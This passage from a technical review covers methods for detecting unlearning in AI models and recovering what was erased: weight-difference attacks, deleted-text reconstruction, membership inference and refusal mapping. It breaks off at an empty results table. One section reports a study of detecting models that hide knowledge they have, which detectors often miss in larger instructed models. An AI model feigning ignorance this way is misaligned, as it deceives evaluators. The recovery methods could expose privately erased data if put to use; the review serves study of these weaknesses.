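A simpler possibility is that the signal in the final layer is just as linear but lies along a direction that accounts for little of the total variation. The direction $v_1$ captures the greatest variation, which may have nothing to do with unlearning. If the second coordinates in the example were 30 and −30 instead of 3 and 1, $v_1$ would follow the second coordinate and show no shift, although the first would still separate the models perfectly. The map cannot rule out this possibility, because supervised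 UMAP uses the labels to draw the groups. A linear classifier tested on new answers would be more informative.

### Models and topics the classifier has not seen

A classifier that is accurate on new answers from the model it was trained on may still fail on other models. The team therefore trained each of four classifiers on the activations of one RMU-unlearned model and tested it on the others. For every model tested, the best classifier scored above 99%, according to Wizwand's *rmu unlearning detection*, but it was presumably the one trained on that same model. Classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi transferred fairly well, but the one trained on LLaMA transferred poorly, which suggests that it had learned features specific to LLaMA.

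It is somewhat surprising that a classifier trained on one family's activations works at all on another's. The hundredth coordinate in Zephyr has no relation to the hundredth coordinate in Yi, and the vectors even differ in length. The successful classifiers may have picked up something general, such as the overall size or spread of the activations, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to identify it. All the models had forgotten the same subject, by one of only two methods.

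*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) offers broader evidence from a related problem, detecting models that know something but act as if they did not. Some of the models learned this behaviour through gradient-based methods borrowed from unlearning, while others followed an instruction in the prompt, with no change to their weights. A detector built on a small language model read short stories by these models and by their untouched originals, and had to decide which kind of model had written each one.

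In the hardest test, the team kept both the model and the topic being tested out of the detector's training data. For instance, a detector tested on a Llama 3 model that hid its knowledge of athletes was trained only on Mistral and Gemma models that hid other topics, such as politicians or wars. It still recognised the gradient-trained models more than 95% of the time. This held for three training methods, although the detector was always trained on the same method it was tested on.

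The detector did much worse on models that were only instructed to keep quiet. It reached at most 73% even after training on stories from the model being tested, and it usually failed when the model and topic were new. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5 it did no better than guessing. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, gradient-trained models were easy to detect at every size, while instructed ones became harder to detect as size increased. A detector that works on models with changed weights may therefore miss a model that has only been given instructions.

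### Could poor writing explain the result?

Ashok and colleagues raise two objections to the 2025 workshop version of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*. The first is that unlearning often makes a model write worse, so the classifier may simply be recognising a damaged model. The second is that the study had not tested unseen models or topics. The published version tests transfer between models, but not between topics.

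The objection is strong for NPO, because Chen and colleagues themselves found that it degrades a model's answers even on unrelated tasks. A classifier can detect bad prose without finding any sign specific to unlearning. Ashok and colleagues found similar damage in their gradient-trained models, whose stories were less fluent and more repetitive than those of the instructed models.

They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, it is

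$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity averaged 5.57 for the gradient-trained models' stories and 4.01 for the instructed models'. To measure repetition, the team counted the distinct three-token sequences in each story, which averaged 228 for the gradient-trained models and 314 for the instructed models.

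However, the individual stories varied so much that these differences can explain only part of the detector's success. The perplexities had spreads of 5.48 and 3.95, and the sequence counts had spreads of 121 and 195. If these are standard deviations and the values roughly follow bell curves, the best cut-off on perplexity would classify about 59% of stories correctly, and the best cut-off on repetition about 64%. These estimates are rough, because the real distributions are probably lopsided and the detector's task was to compare the models with their originals, but both are far below the detector's 95%. The detector may use forms of bad writing that neither measure captures, or changes in style that do not make the writing worse.

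The objection is weaker for RMU. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to compute the perplexity of Yi-34B's answers before and after RMU. The perplexity distributions differed on WMDP questions but were nearly the same on MMLU questions. The classifier still identified the model from its MMLU answers 96% of the time. In one example, both versions answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly and gave sensible explanations. Loss of fluency, at least as GPT-2 measures it, therefore cannot fully explain the classifier's accuracy. RMU could also have changed the answers' length, layout or tone, which perplexity does not directly measure.

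People notice the change too, but unreliably. Ashok and colleagues showed ten computer science students labelled examples and asked them to pick out the models that were hiding something. The students were right 70% of the time about a gradient-trained model and 64% of the time about an instructed one. Agreement among them was low, at 0.22 and 0.03 respectively, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

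Researchers could test the objection by damaging a copy of the original model in some other way, such as adding random noise to its weights, until its answers are as hard to predict as the unlearned model's. If the classifier flags this copy too, it is detecting damage. They could also compare only answers with similar perplexity and length.

### Unlearning, or any further training?

A fluent model can differ from its original because someone trained it further, as developers constantly do, for instance to improve its coding or give it a friendlier tone. The experiments in the conference presentation by Chen and colleagues compare each original with its unlearned version and include no model that had only ordinary fine-tuning. They therefore show that a classifier can tell these pairs of models apart, but not that the differences it detects are specific to unlearning.

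This matters most for the strong results with activations, because almost any change to a model's weights alters its activations at least slightly. A classifier trained on many labelled answers from two particular models may learn to tell them apart whatever caused the difference. The position of the RMU trace is somewhat more specific, since it appears in the layers that RMU modifies, but an ordinary update to only those layers could also leave a shift there.

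The transfer results in *Seamless Deception* make it unlikely that the detector only learned to recognise individual models. They do not make up for the missing control, because the honest models were again untouched originals. All the gradient-trained models had also been trained on the same set of ordinary instructions and answers to preserve their general abilities. That training could itself have changed how they write stories, and the detector could have learned to recognise its effects in any model.

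A suitable control would be a copy of the same original model, trained on harmless material for as many steps as the unlearning run and with as large a change to the weights. A second copy could be trained on the retain set alone. If the classifier was not trained on such models and still labels most of their answers as coming from an original, it has found something more specific than further training. If it labels them as unlearned, researchers could add them to its training data and see whether it learns to distinguish them from unlearned models.

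The detector's practical usefulness would depend largely on how often it flags models that have only had ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 models, of which 20 are unlearned, 200 are untouched and 780 have had ordinary fine-tuning. A detector that flags 95% of the unlearned models and 5% of the untouched ones makes 19 correct detections and 10 false alarms. If it also flags 5% of the fine-tuned models, that adds 39 false alarms, and 28% of the flagged models are really unlearned. If it instead flags 60% of the fine-tuned models, that adds 468 false alarms, and the share falls to 4%.

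## Reading the erased content from the change in the weights

A classifier can flag a model as unlearned without identifying what the developer removed, but someone who has the weights from before and after the unlearning can often find this out by subtracting one set from the other. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), Hu, Wang and colleagues used the difference between two image classifiers to reconstruct deleted pictures. Newer methods recover the names of concepts erased from image generators and the text erased from language models.

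These methods need white-box access to the model from both before and after unlearning. Anyone has this access when both versions are public. Some employees and auditors also have it, because companies keep old versions of their models for audits or in case an update fails.

### Why the difference points to the erased concept

A layer of a neural network multiplies an incoming vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an edit changes the matrix to $W'$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W\,a$, where $\Delta W = W' - W$.

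Suppose a developer makes the layer forget a concept that reaches it as the vector $v$. The forget loss depends on $W$ only through the output $Wv$, so its gradient is $g\,v^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to that output. Each training step therefore changes the matrix by some column vector times $v^\top$. As Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights*, any number of steps on the same input still adds up to

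$$\Delta W = u\,v^\top$$

for some vector $u$. This is a rank-one change. It affects the layer's response to inputs that resemble $v$ and has no effect on inputs at right angles to it.

An attacker can use this to test words. Let $v$ and a word's vector $c$ both have length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The edit changes the layer's response to the word by $u\,(v\cdot c)$, which has squared length $\lVert u\rVert^2\cos^2\theta$. For $v$ itself the squared length is $\lVert u\rVert^2$, so the word accounts for a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the change. This share is 1 for a word that points the same way as $v$, one quarter for a word at 60 degrees, and zero for a word at right angles.

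Real edits are more complicated because a forget set contains many inputs, and the vectors that reach a layer shift as training changes the layers before it. The weight difference then has several important directions, and the attacker has to find a set of words that explains them together.

### How TRACER finds the words

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, a method that uses the change in a diffusion model's weights to identify the concepts erased from it. Diffusion models generate images or videos by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. The attacker has the base weights, the edited weights and a list of words that includes the erased concepts, but does not know how many concepts the publisher erased or which unlearning method it used.

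The attacker first subtracts the weights, one matrix at a time, which also shows which layers the publisher edited. For each difference they compute the Gram matrix $M = \Delta W^\top \Delta W$. For any input $c$,

$$c^\top M c = \lVert \Delta W\,c\rVert^2,$$

so the Gram matrix records how strongly the edit acts on each input. For example,

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad M = \begin{pmatrix}25 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

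The output for the input (1, 0) changes by (3, 4), whose squared length is 25, while the output for (0, 1) does not change.

Gram matrices also let the attacker combine evidence from different layers. Two layers may take the same text vectors as input but produce outputs of different lengths, so their weight differences have different shapes and cannot be added. Their Gram matrices have the same shape because it depends only on the input's length. TRACER groups the edited matrices by the kind of input they receive and adds up the Gram matrices in each group. It can first rescale them so that one heavily edited layer does not dominate the sum. The sum, $G$, is the group's footprint.

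Next, the attacker turns each word on the list into a vector. They put the word into a few short prompts, such as "a photo of a church", run these through the network, and average the vectors that reach the edited layers. Vectors for different words share a lot, so a word could score well just because its vector resembles all the others. TRACER can therefore shrink the directions that the whole list shares. It then scales every vector to length 1.

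The score for a set of words $S$ is the share of the footprint that they explain together:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}.$$

Here $P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the words' vectors, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one word and a rank-one change, this expression equals the $\cos^2\theta$ from above.

TRACER picks words one at a time, each time choosing the word that adds the most to what the earlier picks explain. Suppose a publisher erased "church" and "parachute", and the footprint has strength 3 along the first coordinate, 1 along the second and 0 along the third.

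| Word | Vector | Share explained alone | Share added after "church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | (1, 0, 0) | 75% | – |
| Chapel | (0.90, 0, 0.44) | 61% | 0% |
| Parachute | (0, 1, 0) | 25% | 25% |

"Church" and "chapel" have the two highest scores, but "chapel" scores well only because it resembles "church", and it adds nothing once "church" is in the set. The second pick is therefore "parachute".

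To decide when to stop, TRACER measures how far the best remaining word stands out from the others:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{median score}}{\text{75th percentile} - \text{median score}}.$$

If the highest score is 0.60, the median 0.02 and the 75th percentile 0.04, the confidence is 29. Once the attacker has found every erased concept, the highest remaining score might be 0.05, the median 0.02 and the 75th percentile 0.03, and the confidence falls to 3. TRACER normally stops at the largest proportional drop in confidence. If confidence rises at first, TRACER stops at the first drop at least 30% as large as the largest, measured on a logarithmic scale.

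The attacker must also choose a few settings, such as how much to even out the layers. With no labelled examples to tune on, TRACER tries 24 combinations and keeps the one with the highest initial confidence. The search takes seconds and generates no images.

### How accurate TRACER is

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on three image generators and two video generators, using sixteen unlearning methods in total. They counted a result as correct only if it named every erased concept and nothing else. TRACER was right every time in most settings, including when two of the methods each erased 20 objects at once from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image generator. It scored 94% in two of the settings with five erased objects and in one with ten. The lowest score was 90%, for three concepts erased from a video model. Results for artists' styles were similar.

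The team left out cases in which an unlearning method, applied to that many concepts, erased them poorly or damaged the model, so the scores describe edits that worked reasonably well.

They also compared TRACER with two slower approaches. The brute-force approach generates images of every candidate word with both models and looks for the largest decline. The adapted membership inference attack measures how much worse the edited model does on sample images of each concept. The table shows the share of erased concepts that each approach placed in its top five when the publisher had erased five. All three approaches were given that number and the same list of 1,000 names.

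| Unlearning method | Membership inference | Brute force | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.8% | 16.2% | 100% |
| UCE | 14.0% | 36.6% | 100% |
| SPEED | 42.4% | 38.8% | 100% |
| ScaPre | 48.2% | 52.0% | 100% |

Brute force did much better with a single erased concept, finding it 76% to 92% of the time. Erasing more concepts causes more side effects, which can be mistaken for intended erasures. For example, a model that has forgotten churches may also draw chapels badly, and the images alone do not show which of the two the publisher meant to erase.

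The team then removed parts of TRACER to test which ones mattered. Without the step-by-step selection, it found only 56% of the concepts that ESD had erased, and between 78% and 83% for the other three methods. Using only one weight matrix per group lowered the share of concepts found by 5 to 16 percentage points, and keeping the directions common to all words lowered it by 8 to 23 points. When TRACER also had to work out the number of concepts, always stopping at the largest drop in confidence reduced its exact-set accuracy to between 64% and 80%.

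TRACER's reported scores for the ConceptPrune method are inconsistent. It identified the exact set of five concepts in 100% of models but the correct number of concepts in only 98%. Identifying the exact set requires getting the number right, so the two scores may come from different batches. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result.

### What the word list leaves out

TRACER can only return words on its list. If the publisher erased "cathedral" and the list contains only "church", the attacker will probably get "church", which may be close enough to be useful. If nothing on the list comes close, TRACER's stopping rule still makes it return at least one word.

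A long list reduces this problem. Deng and colleagues built one with 73,406 entries by adding an English dictionary to their 1,000 object names, and they showed that TRACER remains fast with about 70,000 entries. But they tested accuracy on objects with the standard list of 1,000 names, and a dictionary contains many more near-synonyms that could displace the right word. They also describe a way to build phrases of up to three words, though it may stop too early and return only part of a phrase.

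People's names are the most sensitive case. Deng and colleagues give the example of a publisher who erases certain people from a model to protect their privacy. The base model can draw many people, so it does not reveal whom the publisher chose to protect, but the weight difference might. The team did not test this. In preliminary checks, the available methods for erasing faces also damaged the model's other images, so the weight changes reflected general damage as well as the erased person.

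### Watching for erased topics in a language model

Zhong and Raghunathan apply singular value decomposition to the weight differences of language models and use the left singular vectors, which describe how an edit changes a layer's output. TRACER's Gram matrices instead describe the inputs that an edit acts on. In the rank-one case $\Delta W = u\,v^\top$, the input direction is $v$ and the output direction is $u$. When the model processes text about the erased topic, the edit shifts its hidden state along $u$.

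The method takes the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. It records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the hidden states and each direction while the model processes ordinary chats, then flags any conversation with a similarity outside that range. It requires the base weights but no examples of the erased topic.

The method's success rate varied widely across three published models. It flagged 95.42% of test conversations on erased content for Circuit Breaker, a model trained to break down internally when it begins to produce harmful text. It flagged 91% for a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter, but only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The false alarm rate on ordinary chats was below 2%.

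A flag shows that a conversation touches something the edit changed, but does not identify the topic. To find the topic, an auditor can run a large collection of chats through the model and read those that produce the most extreme similarities. "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of these chats for the model that had unlearned it, compared with 2 and 4 for the other two models. The evidence for Zephyr-RMU was weaker, with "virus" in 30 chats compared with 11 and 18. This approach fails if no chat in the collection mentions the erased topic.

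The same directions can help undo the unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged components from Zephyr-RMU's hidden states as it answered hazardous biology questions. Unlearning had lowered the model's score from 63.7 to 31.2, and removing the components raised it to 56.2, recovering about 77% of the loss. This required a looser threshold, which raised the false alarm rate to 8.5%. The same treatment did not work on the Harry Potter model, which kept giving wrong facts about the books.

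### Reconstructing the deleted text

An attacker may want to recover the deleted text itself. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method that reconstructs it from two versions of a language model, without any hint about its contents. TRACE and TRACER are by different teams.

The method begins with the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. When a model trains on a sentence, only the rows for tokens in that sentence receive a gradient through the input. If the model unlearns only a few sentences, most rows stay exactly the same, and the attacker can list the tokens in the deleted text by finding the rows that changed.

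The attacker then has to put the tokens in order. Unlearning makes the deleted text less likely, so its perplexity should be low in the original model and much higher in the unlearned one. The attack scores a candidate text $x$ by

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - \text{PPL}_{\text{original}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}(x)^{A}},$$

where the exponent $A$ grows with the length of the text. These invented values, with $A = 2$, show why the score divides by the original perplexity:

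| Candidate | Original perplexity | Unlearned perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 5 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Another sentence from the training data | 5 | 5.5 | 0.02 |
| The same tokens in random order | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.002 |

The jumbled tokens have by far the largest gap, but the original model gives them such low probability that their score is tiny. The attacker builds sentences one token at a time, first keeping a wide range of promising openings and then completing them one by one.

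The TRACE team fine-tuned language models on invented author profiles and news sentences, then made them unlearn eight random samples at a time. Their attack compared each model before and after unlearning. On LLaMA2-7B, it recovered 90% to 96% of the deleted samples with every word in order, across six unlearning methods. One was the news sentence "It feels like a process which has now passed its best before date." Ranking candidates only by the original model's perplexity recovered at most 38%, so most of the success came from the comparison. With 128 deleted samples, the attack still recovered 71% to 74%.

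Most of these models were fine-tuned on the text for five passes, so they had memorised it unusually well. On TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the attack recovered 51% of news samples after four passes and 84% after six. A typical document in a large model's training data is probably much harder to recover, unless the model was trained on many copies of it.

An attacker who can see only the probabilities of output tokens has to search the whole vocabulary. After four passes, this restriction reduced exact recovery on TinyLlama from 51% to 28%. Retraining without the deleted samples reduced it to 5%, even when the attacker had full access to both sets of weights. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, use the same table for reading and writing tokens, so unlearning changes almost every row. In that case the attack keeps only the 6,000 rows that changed most, and it still recovered 65% to 71% of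 the profiles.

### Why a small change does not hide the content

A developer can't hide the erased content from TRACER just by making the change in the weights smaller, because TRACER's score depends on the direction of the change and not on its size. If every entry of $\Delta W$ becomes a hundred times smaller, the footprint $G$ becomes ten thousand times smaller, but $G$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $\phi(S)$, so every word keeps the same score. Attacks that reconstruct deleted images also rely on direction. *UnlearnShield* (2026) describes them as searching for an input whose simulated deletion changes the weights in the same direction as the real deletion, using cosine distance, which ignores the size of the change.

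TRACER discards matrices whose relative change is below $10^{-8}$, to exclude numerical noise. The smallest change in the experiments was about ten thousand times larger than this threshold. An edit small enough to escape the filter would probably no longer make the model forget anything.

Keeping the change small may even make the content easier to read. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the log-probability of the forget set falls by about $g\cdot\Delta$, where $g$ is the direction of steepest decrease. The shortest change that achieves a chosen fall $k$ is

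$$\Delta = \frac{k\,g}{\lVert g\rVert^2},$$

which points exactly along $g$. Take $g = (3, 4)$ and $k = 1$. The shortest change is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.20. The change (0.28, 0.04) lowers the log-probability by the same amount, but its length is 0.28 and it points 45 degrees away from $g$. A developer who minimises movement, for instance with a drift penalty, therefore tends to remove everything from the update except the direction that depends on the forget set. *WARP* (2025) likewise warns that staying close to the original weights increases leakage.

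The defences tested in *TRACE* support this. In one, the developer kept only the largest 1% of the gradient's entries at each unlearning step and set the rest to zero. The model then barely forgot the text, whose perplexity was 2.3, compared with 20.2 after normal unlearning. Yet the attack recovered 82% of the words in order on average, compared with 88% without the defence. Adding random noise, which changed the direction of the update, protected the text better. The strongest noise reduced recovery to 41% but also weakened the unlearning, with perplexity falling to 16.3.

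Compressing the finished model also failed to prevent recovery of the deleted text. Storing the weights with 4-bit precision left exact recovery at 95%. Setting half the weights to zero reduced the average share of recovered words from 96% to 64%, but it also lowered the deleted text's perplexity from 16.1 to 5.1, which undid much of the unlearning.

### When the update also contains ordinary fine-tuning

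A developer may remove a concept and improve the model in the same release, so the weight difference mixes both changes. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Zhong and Raghunathan test such an update.

Four of the six unlearning methods in *TRACE* also train on retained data in the same update, and the attack works about as well against them on the larger models. But the model had already learned that data, so this is a weak substitute for new fine-tuning. In another test, the developer fine-tuned the unlearned model on up to 500 retained samples before releasing it. This changed more rows of the embedding table, which gave the attacker a longer list of tokens to search. Recovery became less accurate as the number of samples grew, but the attack still worked better than using the original model's perplexity alone.

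Fine-tuning should hide an erased concept better when the new training data covers a few narrow subjects than when it is varied. Suppose the unlearning contributes 1 unit to the footprint, along a single direction, and the fine-tuning contributes 9 units in directions at right angles to it. If varied data spreads those 9 units equally over 900 directions, the erased concept accounts for 10% of the footprint and each fine-tuning direction for 0.1%, so the erased concept still stands out clearly. If narrow data spreads them equally over only three directions, each accounts for 30%, and the erased concept ranks fourth, behind three directions that could be mistaken for it.

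An attacker cannot tell the decoys from the erased concept by TRACER's footprint alone. Reversing the sign of a weight difference leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, since $(-\Delta W)^\top(-\Delta W) = \Delta W^\top\Delta W$. An edit that teaches a model to draw churches could therefore leave the same footprint as one that makes it forget them. The attacker can tell them apart by generating images for the few words on TRACER's shortlist with both models, which takes far less work than testing the whole vocabulary. The score in *TRACE* does not have this problem, because perplexity rises for forgotten text and falls for newly learned text.

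Results from ordinary models confirm that the main directions of a weight difference are not specific to unlearning. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three popular chat models, it found subjects that the developers had apparently added or emphasised, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words, reported in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Its descriptions of hidden topics scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 on one model, but on models fine-tuned on news stories it scored 1.25, barely above the baseline of 1.00. They did not test it on unlearning, and a mixed update would require it to describe two kinds of change at once.

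In federated learning, the server usually combines updates from many participants before it sends out the next version of the shared model. In its federated scenario, *TRACE* assumes that a single participant's unlearning update is the only change between two versions, which is the easiest case for an attacker. Combining updates may protect that participant from the others, but it does not protect against a server that receives each update separately.

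## Finding the forgotten items when only the unlearned model is available

An attacker needs both versions of a model to subtract one set of weights from the other. Often only the unlearned version is public, because the developer removed the material before release. An attacker who suspects unlearning, perhaps because of a classifier like the one by Chen and colleagues, must then search that version alone for the forgotten items.

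*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple form of this problem. The attacker receives a language model that has unlearned one question and its answer, and must pick out that question from a list. The team calls this test Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA).

### One forgotten question among several

*FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), a copy of the same paper with the first two authors in the other order, describes the experiments in full. They used Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, and two collections of questions. TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and a model learns the answers through fine-tuning. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) covers 200 public figures whom the model learned about in its original training.

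The published abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but the experiments use only gradient difference. This method applies gradient ascent to the forget set and ordinary training to a retain set. The team ran it for 600 passes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices.

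The attacker scores each question on the list and picks the one with the highest score. For the text signal, the unlearned model answers every question and GPT-4 judges which answer looks unlearned. The loss signal measures how improbable the text is under the model, which requires token probabilities. The gradient signal measures how much the model's weights would change if the model were trained on the question, which requires access to the weights. The table shows how often the attacker picked the right question out of five using each signal.

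| Signal | Questions on any subject | Questions on the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter divided by gradient elsewhere | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The scores cover 101 unlearned models, or 71 for the text signal. With so few models, luck alone would typically move the score from random guessing by four or five points, so none of the signals that work without the weights is clearly better than guessing. The adapter signal still found the right question among 1,000 candidates 98% of the time, while the loss signal never did.

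The attacker can also find the forgotten question without a short list. On RWKU, the team first used the adapter signal to choose the three most likely people out of 200, then scored every question about them. The forgotten question ranked first for 27 of 30 models.

### Why the gradient works better than the loss

A question can have a high loss because the model unlearned it or because it was always difficult. Suppose three questions have losses of 1, 2 and 4 in the original model, and unlearning raises the first to 2.5. The third still has the highest loss, so an attacker who picks the question with the highest loss picks the wrong one. Subtracting the original losses would give 1.5, 0 and 0, which would identify the first question as the unlearned one. When Mou and colleagues used the original model to make this comparison, accuracy rose from 20% to 49%.

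The size of the gradient has the same weakness, since difficult questions tend to have large gradients. Dividing the adapter's gradient by the gradient elsewhere removes much of this effect. Take a single input vector $x$ to one layer, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients for the three matrices are

$$\nabla_W = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_B = g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A = (B^\top g)\,x^\top.$$

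Dividing the size of the adapter's gradients by the size of $\nabla_W$ gives

$$\frac{\lVert Ax\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lVert B^\top g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The size of the error cancels, so the ratios depend only on how closely the question lines up with the correction that unlearning added. With $A = (1, 0)$, for example, the first ratio is 0.8 for the input (4, 3) and 0 for the input (0, 5), even if the second question is much harder.

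This derivation is simplified, because a real question has many tokens and passes through many layers. But it fits the results, since the adapter's gradient alone found the question 79% of the time and the division raised this to 99%. Mou and colleagues offer another explanation, that unlearning leaves a sharp bump in the loss around the forgotten question. They found more curvature there, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which seems too small to explain near-perfect accuracy.

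The 99% also depends on the attacker receiving the adapter as a separate file. Anyone who has that file can recover the original model by leaving the adapter out. If the developer merges $BA$ into $W$ before publishing, the attacker can compute only ordinary gradients. The paper's closest test to this case, which used gradients outside the adapter, found the question 33% of the time. The team takes the attack's success with adapters of many sizes as a sign that it would also work on fully fine-tuned models, but the adapter was separate in all those tests.

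The text result may be weak because the model had not unlearned for long enough. In one example, a model still answered correctly after 600 passes that an invented author was born in Brussels, and switched to Montreal only at 700. GPT-4 can hardly spot a forgotten question that the model still answers correctly. Longer unlearning did strengthen the adapter signal. The forgotten question's lead over the runner-up grew about sevenfold over the course of training, and about twentyfold when the model unlearned 20 questions about a person instead of one.

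### How refusals outline what a model forgot

Some unlearning methods teach a model to decline questions about the forget set, and these refusals are visible to anyone who can query the model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusals can reveal the forgotten questions, even to an attacker who sees only text and has no list that contains them. The attacker does know the retained questions and builds new ones from their names and phrasings.

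Suppose a clinic's model responds as follows:

| Patient | Where was she born? | Who is her doctor? | Is she receiving HIV treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Maria | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Clara | Answers | Answers | Answers |

A general rule against discussing HIV would produce refusals for all three patients, and a model with no information about Maria would refuse all three questions about her. A refusal only on the question about Maria and HIV suggests that the developer removed something about Maria and HIV, which is probably what she wanted to keep private.

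In real models, unlearning one fact often makes the model refuse neighbouring questions too, so Au and colleagues gather evidence over many questions and return to the most suspicious names before deciding. They tested this search on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with three unlearning methods and three sets of invented facts. When the model had unlearned facts about one person, or one pair of linked entities, the search identified the target in every run. It then recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset. A forgotten question counted as recovered if another language model judged that the search had returned a question on the same topic. Between 32% and 42% of the questions that the search returned were not in the forget set.

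When the model had unlearned two people, the search always ranked both above everyone else but sometimes returned the wrong number of names. In five of nine runs on one pair of TOFU authors, it returned one or three names instead of two.

Au and colleagues report that the search can need 99.7% fewer questions than trying every combination. It found a TOFU author with 2,488 questions out of a possible 804,138. Most of that saving comes from removing duplicates. The 804,138 combinations pair 223 names with 3,606 phrasings, many of which mean the same thing. The search first reduces the phrasings to 30 short factual questions, which leaves 6,690 combinations, and 2,488 is 37% of those. Without this reduction, the search still found the right author in 87.5% of runs with 5,000 questions.

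### Hiding the answer without hiding the target

The unlearning methods differ in how much they expose about the forgotten items. Besides NPO, the team tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) and LUNAR. DPO trains a model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer. LUNAR moves the hidden states for forget-set questions towards those for questions the model really can't answer. The last column shows the word overlap between the model's reply and the original answer, where 0 means none.

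| Method | Forgotten questions recovered | Recovered questions that were really forgotten | Overlap with the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% | 0.23 |
| NPO | 94% | 53% | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% | 0.12 |

DPO and NPO spread refusals widely, so the attacker finds nearly all the forgotten questions but also flags many that were not forgotten. LUNAR's refusals stay closer to the forgotten questions, so the attacker finds fewer of them, but each one flagged is more likely to be correct. It is uncertain whether LUNAR really exposes fewer forgotten questions, however, because its results on TOFU varied greatly between runs.

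NPO suppressed the answers best but still exposed 94% of the questions. On one dataset, its replies shared no words with the original answers, yet the search recovered 96% of the forgotten questions. Au and colleagues conclude that suppressing an answer and concealing what was forgotten are separate security properties. Standard unlearning tests check only whether the model still gives the answer.

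Changing where or how the model refuses doesn't easily solve this. A narrow refusal reveals the target, while a broad one makes the model less useful and still has a boundary that an attacker can look for. Varying the wording wouldn't help much either, because the search also compares meanings and combines many replies. Au and colleagues suggest aiming for behavioural indistinguishability, where an observer can't reliably tell forgotten questions from ordinary ones by the model's outputs, but they do not build such a defence.

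The attack would probably be harder outside these benchmarks. The models had all been trained on the invented people in the questions, so a refusal was unusual. A public chatbot can't answer questions about most private individuals, and its ordinary "I don't know" could look like a deletion. The attack also relies on the target appearing in the retained questions, so it may miss someone the developer removed completely.

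### Sorting facts into retained, forgotten and never seen

An auditor has to distinguish items a model was made to forget from items it never learned. SVELA (Selective Verification of Erasure from LLM Answers), a competition at the Italian language-technology event EVALITA 2026, tested whether competitors could do this with only the unlearned models. Fu and colleagues sorted records into the same three groups, but they could compare the model before and after unlearning.

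*SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) used 800 fictional actors with Italian, Spanish, French or German names and 20 facts about each. Of the facts, 64% were retained, 16% were forgotten and 20% were never in the training data. The organisers applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Teams had to classify whole people in one task and single facts in the other. They submitted code, which the organisers also ran on models that the teams had never seen.

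Four teams described their systems, and all of them trained a classifier on signals from the model. The winner, priyam_saha17, combined hidden states with measures of confidence. *MALTO at SVELA* (Munis, Sabato and colleagues) added attention patterns, which describe how a model weighs the earlier words in a text. *Ita-Lib at SVELA* (Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero, 2026) averaged the hidden states of the last four layers, and *Eraserhead at SVELA* (Berta and Cerquitelli) used statistics of the output scores.

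The official measure was the average F1 score over the three classes. For one class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the system's labels for that class that are right and $R$ is the share of the class that it finds. Someone who assigns labels at random, in the same proportions as the data, has $P$ and $R$ both equal to the class's share. That person's expected F1 scores are about 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, which average 0.333. These are the official results for whole people on the larger model, with two trivial strategies added:

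| System | Retained | Forgotten | Never seen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
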